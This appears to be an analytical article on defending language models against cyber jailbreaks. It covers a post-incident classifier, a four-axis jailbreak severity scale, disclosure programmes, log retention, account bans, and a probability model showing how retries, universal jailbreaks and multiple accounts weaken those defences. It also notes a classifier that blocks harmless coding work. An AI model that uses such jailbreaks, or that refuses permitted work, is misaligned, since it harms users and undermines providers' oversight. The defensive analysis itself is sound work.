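Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may provide some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

An attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. The 99% figure also applies only to the reported technique, not to new methods or substantially altered versions of it.

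Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic didn't say how much more often. If Anthropic assessed the jailbreak correctly, it interrupted more harmless work to block other work that was probably harmless too. That makes the change a poor security measure, though it may have been worthwhile to get the model back.

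### A scale for severity

The company and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, have drafted a scale for this, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws, and recommends that practitioners pay attention to CJS.

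Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single flaw | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
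| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation, the first and third axes, both involve expertise, but the first concerns skill in hacking and the third concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could require a very skilled prompter and still give that person hacking abilities beyond an expert's. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick out the few good answers still supplies much of the expertise.

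If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational (CJS-0). Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a level. The levels above zero are low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

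Assessors can raise the computed level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it. They can raise it when a single output is very dangerous by itself, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow and unreliable. They can also raise it when the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or when someone could combine it with other known jailbreaks to do much more damage.

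The floor prevents a company from calculating a high score and then arguing it down. But the company can still choose low scores for the individual axes, and a zero for capability gain ends the process immediately. Based on Anthropic's findings, Amazon's technique would probably have been CJS-0. Officials who believed it unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities would have scored it high on both capability gain and breadth. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument, but it would have shown that the two sides disagreed about what the technique could unlock, which they could then have tested.

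Anthropic illustrates the scoring with the Log4Shell flaw. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw today would score CJS-0 because the capability gain is now zero, but it would have scored as more severe in December 2021.

This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but as with Anthropic's rule on finding flaws, the result depends on what other companies release. If one of them releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the scores for individual jailbreaks could fall while the total danger rises.

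In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. That system also resembles the one for software flaws, and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

### Reporting a jailbreak

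A severity scale is only useful if the people who find jailbreaks can report them to the developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the CJS scale and want equivalents for other catastrophic risks, but argue that the system for reporting jailbreaks is poor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the developers he criticises.

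Researchers found that only Anthropic and OpenAI offered outsiders a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks. Participants must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their findings, which the company grades by criteria they can't see. The agreements can prevent participants from discussing a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it. It is also unclear whether the agreements let participants warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

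Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, launched after the suspension, is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but submissions are unpaid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the difference between the two programmes reflects outside pressure more than the size of the risk, which is plausible given the cyber programme's timing.

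Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google's reason is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable gives their argument some support, since it took under three weeks, although it targeted one technique. Barton-Cooper also says he emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

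They propose that an independent clearinghouse receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company at once. Researchers could publish after a limited period. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. An independent grader would also address the main weakness of the CJS scale, which is that developers have an incentive to give low scores to jailbreaks of their own models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that member companies signed in March 2025 to warn each other about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use it.

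### What else is watching

A classifier gives no warning when it misses an attack, so the provider needs other ways to detect one. Anthropic therefore requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable. It acknowledges that the policy has hurt its goodwill with customers, but says it needs the records to investigate and fix jailbreaks. When someone reports a new technique, Anthropic can search the past month of conversations for other people who have used it. Such records could also help test claims like the one about the Chinese-linked group.

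Keeping records for a month is fairly short for finding an attack spread over many conversations. By the end of a three-month weapons project, the first two months of ordinary traffic would have been deleted. Reviewers would have to notice something early or keep suspicious conversations for longer.

A provider that identifies a suspicious account can restrict or ban it, as OpenAI does. A ban stops the attacker from using what they have learned about the classifier until they get another account. Bans work best when accounts are hard to replace, for instance because they require identity checks or belong to an employer. But bans can also discourage researchers whose findings the provider wants to hear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers who look for jailbreaks outside an official programme usually break the provider's usage policies and may have no clear legal protection.

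For urgent cases, Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid or banking system. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also includes incident response and disclosure alongside monitoring and blocking.

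The promise of immediate action matters because a good repair takes time. Fable was offline while Anthropic trained the new classifier in June. If a severe jailbreak appeared while the model was in use, the company would probably have to choose between a crude fix, such as sharply lowering the classifier's threshold, and taking the model down again.

### Slow, costly and detectable

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak. It wants jailbreaks that work broadly to be very hard to find, and it wants to limit easily found ones so that they unlock very little. Monitoring should catch successful attacks quickly. These measures reinforce each other, because an attacker who needs more attempts gives the provider more chances to notice.

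A simple model shows how much this can help. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance (p) of getting a forbidden answer, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance (d) of getting the account banned. The chance of getting one answer before a ban is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

An attacker who needs ten answers, and a new jailbreak for each, has to succeed ten times in a row. In this invented example, the chance of doing that on one account is about one in 56 million, which illustrates why providers put so much effort into making jailbreaks narrow.

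The protection is much weaker against a universal jailbreak. Suppose the first success gives the attacker a method that always works, and each later answer carries a 5% chance of a ban. The chance of getting all ten answers is 17% × 0.95⁹, or about 11%. Nearly all the protection from requiring ten answers is gone. To restore it, the provider would have to detect successful attacks as well as failed ones.

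The model also assumes that the attacker has only one account. With ten accounts, the chance of getting at least one forbidden answer rises from 17% to 84%. If the attacker needs only one answer, bans mostly add the cost of more accounts.

The cost of jailbreaking a model varies a lot between companies. FAR.AI tried to measure what it costs to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, which a serious attacker could easily afford. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so withstanding this test doesn't mean that a model is secure.

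The argument for making misuse slow, difficult and detectable is therefore strongest for long projects and weakest when one answer, or one destructive command by an agent, is enough to cause harm. Added difficulty still reduces the number of people who can carry out such an attack, but detecting it afterwards may not prevent the harm.

Late detection is more useful in cybersecurity than in biology. If Anthropic discovers that someone used Fable to find a serious flaw, it can look up the conversation and warn the software's developer, who may be able to release a fix before an attack. If someone has obtained a missing step in making a pathogen, the provider can ban the account and alert the authorities, but it can't withdraw the answer, and there may be no equivalent of a software fix.
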